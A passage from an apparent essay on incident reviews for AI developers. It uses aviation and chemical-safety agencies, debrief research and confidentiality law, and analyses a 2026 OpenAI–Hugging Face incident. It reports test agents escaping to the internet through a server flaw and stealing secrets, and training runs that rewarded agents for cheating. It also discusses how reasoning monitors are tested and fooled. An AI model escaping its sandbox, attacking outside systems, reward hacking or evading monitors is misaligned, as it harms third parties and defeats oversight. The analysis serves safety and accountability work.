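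That test can mislead when a hazard is rare. If an event would happen about once every ten years without the rule, there is an 82% chance that it wouldn't happen in two years anyway. Managers who delete the rule after two years without an incident have learned almost nothing about whether it works. For severe hazards, they should ask whether a stronger control now does the same job. For example, once software automatically cuts off a runaway test, the company may no longer need a rule that requires staff to check on it every hour.

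People also have a personal reason to leave old rules alone. Hale and colleagues point out that regulators are more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for overregulating an old one. A manager who deletes a rule a month before an accident may face similar blame. Developers can reduce the fear of this by having the person who approves new rules also approve removals, in writing and with the evidence attached.

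## Checking the changes and publishing the review

After choosing corrective actions, a company has to check whether staff carried them out and whether they worked. The people harmed by the incident and other developers with similar systems will also want to know.

### When to close a corrective action

A company can close an action once it has evidence that staff made the change, that the change works, and that the problem has not come back. In the email fraud example, the change was a limit that holds a new account's messages after it has emailed 200 strangers. A release record showing that the limit is live on every account is evidence that engineers made the change. To check that it works, a tester can open a new account, email 300 dummy addresses and confirm that the last 100 messages are never sent. The fraud team then checks every month for new accounts that have cheated people by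 bulk email.

Even the first kind of evidence can be hard to find in public. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI listed its responses under "Changes made", but many entries describe work in progress. For example, the company "is developing" tools for testing its own defences, and its protocol for misaligned behaviour "will" set triggers for escalation. The plan includes no owners or completion dates.

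The same report describes a repair that looked complete but wasn't. OpenAI brought a rebuilt software server online early on 6 July, after blocking the weaknesses it knew about. Around noon that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed, so anyone who checked then would have concluded that the repair worked. Less than 48 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. Trying to reproduce the original failure only tests whether the original route is closed. For a serious hazard, someone who did not design the repair should also spend time looking for another route, and OpenAI says it is starting to use its own models for this.

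As a rough rule, a company should wait three times the usual gap between incidents before it treats the absence of new ones as evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a problem used to occur at random three times a year. If nothing has improved, the chance of four months without an incident is still 37% (e⁻¹), while the chance of a year without one is 5% (e⁻³). A company can't wait three decades to check on a disaster that happens once a decade, so it has to track something more common that tends to come first, such as the number of times per thousand runs that agents try to contact one another without permission. It should also repeat the check for each new model, since training can bring a behaviour back.

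### How two US agencies track their recommendations

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), like the NTSB, can recommend changes but can't order them, so both agencies rely heavily on publicity. They publish the status of each recommendation and track it until they close it, which usually takes the NTSB several years.

When the NTSB or CSB issues a recommendation, the agency, not the recipient, judges the response. At the NTSB, a separate division evaluates each response and drafts a letter for Board members to approve, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*. At the CSB, staff evaluate the response and the Board votes on the recommendation's status, according to its *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*.

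The NTSB can close a safety recommendation once the recipient has done what it asked, even if the action is weak, as a case in its *Safety Recommendations* shows. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard, because a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's controls unscrew. In April 2026 the NTSB closed three recommendations after the manufacturer had acted on them. Mechanics must now fit a new lock ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism, so they no longer have to judge whether the old one is still sound. The manufacturer also rewrote the assembly instructions and sent operators a notice about unapproved seals. A notice is a much weaker action than a compulsory new part, but both earned the same status.

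In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations. It closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so 88% of those closures were acceptable. It counts closures by recipient, so the 67 are not a share of the 131. The NTSB's older *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives rates between 80% and 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008.

In August 2026, a counter on the CSB's *RSS Feeds* page showed that 927 of the Board's 1,054 recommendations were closed (also 88%), including some that recipients had rejected. The CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, a 2017 breakdown, shows that recipients had done what the Board wanted, or better, for 523 of 599 closed recommendations (87%). They had refused or ignored 23. The other 53 no longer applied, or the Board had reconsidered or replaced them.

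Some recipients act on recommendations less often than these averages suggest. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an analysis by journalists at Indiana University and InvestigateTV, found that nearly 25% of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced after a later crash. The federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). Public tracking let reporters count these cases, but it did not make either agency comply.

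Some details of the two systems are worth copying:

- A recipient that has sent the CSB no reply after 270 days gets an unacceptable status, so silence is not a way to avoid a bad grade.
- A promise counts as acceptable at the CSB only if it comes with a written timetable.
- The NTSB's yearly report must list certain rejected recommendations with both sides' explanations, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49 Transportation*, a summary of the statute.
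- The CSB periodically surveys recipients of major closed recommendations to see whether they still follow them, as the CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* notes.

Neither agency's acceptance rate measures lives saved. The NTSB's 2008 *Status Definitions* page says the Board did no formal studies of what its recommendations cost or achieved.

### A public record for an AI developer

An AI developer could publish a similar record with an entry for each corrective action. The entry for the email limit might look like this (the figures are invented).

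| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | New customers could email thousands of strangers before anyone read an alert |
| Action | The software holds bulk email from new accounts until a reviewer has read a sample |
| Owner and deadline | Head of enforcement, 1 March |
| Evidence that staff did it | Live on all accounts since 24 February |
| Evidence that it works | Stopped 50 of 50 test accounts |
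| Side effects | Delayed 3% of honest new customers, typically by two hours |
| Recurrence | One bulk fraud since the change, through an account more than a year old |
| Status | Open, because the limit does not cover old accounts |
| Who set the status | Internal audit, which does not report to the owner |

The entry leaves out the threshold of 200 because fraudsters would stop at 199 if they knew it. Most other fields contain little that an attacker could use.

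The developer needs only five statuses: on schedule, overdue, closed as effective, closed with an alternative, and refused. An entry should become overdue automatically when its deadline passes. A refusal should include the manager's reasons and the reviewers' reply. After a critical incident, the outside investigators should set the status. If OpenAI had kept such a record in 2025, anyone could look up what happened to the six changes it promised after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

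### Do reviews improve performance?

The best evidence comes from research on debriefs, also called after-action reviews, in which people discuss a task soon after finishing it. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with 2,136 participants, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations compared with no debrief, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. Results were similar for teams and individuals, and for simulations and real work.

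Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur published a larger analysis in 2021, covering 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Across several measures of how well training had worked, they found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 79th. The best format depended partly on the kind of task.

These are large effects for a practice that takes few resources, but neither analysis shows that reviews prevent disasters. Most of the research measures people who do a task, discuss it and then do something similar. After a rare disaster, the review may take months, most of its readers will not have been involved, and the same situation may never come up again.

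A single company would struggle to show from its own record that its reviews reduce incidents. Suppose a developer averages four serious incidents a year and good reviews halve that to two. Even without any improvement, it would have a 24% chance of two or fewer incidents in a given year. It would need about three years at the lower rate before luck became an unlikely explanation, and by then it would be running different models.

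The research applies much more directly to drills. A developer can send on-call staff a simulated alert every month, time their response and debrief them. This gives people the repeated practice that the studies measured, and it produces enough results to show whether they are getting faster.

### Would OpenAI's monitors have caught the agents?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also claims that current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

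This is a back-test on a single known incident. It is worth having, because a monitor that couldn't find the activity even afterwards would be useless, and no such monitor was running on these tests in July. The claim is also consistent with the dates, since agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later.

The claim is still weaker than it sounds. While reviewing old transcripts, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved, but it doesn't say whether the deployed version includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI tested the monitor on the case it had tuned it to catch, and the result is little evidence of how the monitor would handle an incident that looks different. OpenAI also doesn't say what activity would have triggered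 the page.

An engineer who is paged may also let the test continue, as staff did after the alert of 27 June. The 30-minute rule should make that less likely, but replaying transcripts can't show how a tired engineer would respond to a page.

No outsider appears to have confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI says advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but does not say whether this claim was among them. OpenAI's own safety governance bodies reviewed the fixes.

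An outside check would add several things:

1. A fair test. Outsiders fix the version of the monitor, then run it on incidents its designers have not studied, including some staged for the purpose.
2. False alarms. They run it on ordinary work as well. At 50,000 runs a day, a monitor that is wrong about one run in 10,000 would page somebody five times a day.
3. Coverage. OpenAI now requires these monitors on training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Outsiders can compare a list of all such runs with a list of the monitored ones.
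4. Response. They plant a realistic alert without warning the staff on call, and time how long the run takes to stop.
5. Resistance. They try to fool the monitor. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), although monitoring of the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost at once.

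Even a monitor that passed all five would not remove the cause of the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address root causes. Some of OpenAI's training runs had rewarded agents for cheating, and catching such an agent with a monitor doesn't make the next one less likely to cheat.

### What a published review should contain

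In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) criticized the August report for omitting the prompt OpenAI had given the agents and the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's own report, which was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from the company's systems.

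The complaint about messages is the least serious, because OpenAI published many of them in a blog post the same day. Leaving out attack code is easy to defend. The missing prompt matters more, because small changes in instructions can greatly alter a model's behaviour, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test without it. The test's designers supply standard prompts, but companies can change them, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about this.

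A larger gap is that the report doesn't cover staff decisions. OpenAI limited it to technical lessons, so readers can learn the minute when agents took control of a server, but not why the on-call staff thought the test could continue or who approved the restart.

A public review should cover at least the following.

| Part | What to publish | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Events | What happened, and separately when staff learned of it | Names of junior staff |
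| Harm | Who lost what, and when the company told them | Victims' identities, unless they agree |
| Model and set-up | The model, its instructions, and which safeguards were off | Trade secrets about training |
| Evidence | Which records reviewers had, how they chose them, and what was missing | Personal data and passwords |
| Causes | Contributing factors, including managers' decisions, and how sure reviewers are of each | Details of a weakness nobody has repaired yet |
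| Disagreement | Objections from reviewers, outside investigators and victims | Only what another row protects |
| Changes | A link to each entry in the public record | Details that would help someone evade a control |

Readers should be able to see where a review has been redacted. OpenAI called one affected service "Organization 1", which protects the service but lets readers know that it exists. Wijk and colleagues began with a statement about redactions and put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets so that nobody would mistake it for an agent's own words. The developer should set a date to reconsider each redaction, because some details become safe to publish later. For example, it can usually publish the details of a software flaw once the software's maker has repaired it and customers have updated.

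### Correcting a published review

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, as Anthropic found when it had to revise its explanation of its models' behaviour. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several updates the companies made to their first statements and argues that these were not a failure, though changing the claims silently would have been.

OpenAI had said, for example, that its forthcoming Astra model was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. In August it disclosed that a different model from the Astra family had taken part in an attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two statements are consistent because OpenAI treats the incidents as separate. But someone who remembered only the first statement could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, so the August disclosure should have referred back to that statement.

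OpenAI's two August documents also differ from each other. The blog post dates the rebuilt server to 8 July, while the report says it was online on 6 July. The blog post concedes a mistake by saying that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the report says only that they "could have".

A useful correction includes the date, the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and whether any finding or corrective action depended on the error. The company should keep the old version available and send the correction to everyone who received the original, especially victims and regulators, who may have already acted on it.

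### How a candid review can be used in court

OpenAI had legal reasons to choose its verbs carefully. Two days before it published, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena about the incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hoefer describes the general problem that a report on what failed and what engineers knew helps prevent the next incident but can be just as valuable to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor.

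Publishing too little also carries risk. Earlier in August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more detail than it had released.

In American law, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an incident to prove negligence. It would probably cover OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but it is much less likely to cover the review that led to that rule. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court declined to extend Rule 407 to tests and reports made after an accident, and other courts have agreed. Rule 407 also limits only what can be used as evidence at trial, so lawyers may still be able to obtain documents about a repair beforehand.

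Companies therefore often turn to legal protections for confidentiality. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer can't refuse to say when she saw an alert just because she also told the company's lawyer.

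Protection can also fail if a company would have needed the document anyway. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, partly because Mandiant already had a contract to do similar work and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. After its 2013 breach, Target ran two investigations, an ordinary one and another to help its lawyers, and a court let it keep most of the second confidential.

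An AI developer can copy Target's arrangement by using the ordinary investigation for the safety review and publishing the results. The danger is that the company will leave all the difficult questions to the lawyers' investigation. OpenAI says that its outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were there to assist its lawyers, which could make it easier to keep some of their work confidential. A company can limit this danger by deciding beforehand that the ordinary investigation will always cover timelines, contributing factors and corrective actions.

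### Protected reporting and safe harbours

Medicine has gone further. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to approved patient safety organisations, which collect them from many hospitals and look for patterns. Courts generally can't force anyone to disclose these analyses. The protection doesn't cover medical records or other documents that exist separately. A judge can also release an analysis for a criminal case if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't available elsewhere.

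Congress used a similar design in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. The law keeps the mandatory report out of civil trials, much as NTSB accident reports are barred from damages suits, but leaves the company's ordinary records open to plaintiffs.

GovAI's brief recommends trying similar protection for AI incidents through safe harbours, which shield a company from certain penalties if it reports early and candidly. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, worries that companies will hide problems if a report automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, where a company often knows about a defect before anyone else can see it. He thinks recalls work when companies have reasons to disclose and face credible consequences if they fail to act (Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident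 Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, reports both views).

The main objection to keeping incident records confidential is that it can hide wrongdoing. Florida's voters accepted a version of this objection in 2004, when they gave patients a constitutional right to see hospitals' records of harmful mistakes. In 2017 the state's supreme court held that hospitals could not withhold records that state law required them to keep, even if they had placed those records in the protected federal system. An AI company might similarly be tempted to send its most damaging documents to a confidential reporting scheme and then claim that nobody else may see them.

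A safe harbour can avoid most of this if it protects only the report and any analysis written for it. Logs, staff messages and earlier warnings should stay available to courts. The company should lose the protection if it reports late, destroys evidence, deliberately conceals something or fails to make the changes it promised. Victims should keep their right to compensation, since the protection is meant to make the company's account more candid, not to reduce what it pays for the harm it causes.

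Such a scheme would still shield some companies that deserve punishment, because an internal analysis is occasionally the only document containing evidence of a bad motive. Whether the scheme is worthwhile despite this depends on how many reports would otherwise never exist, which nobody has measured for AI. Legislators could therefore begin with near misses, which have few or no victims to compensate, and require the agency running the scheme to publish how many reports it receives and what developers changed as a result.
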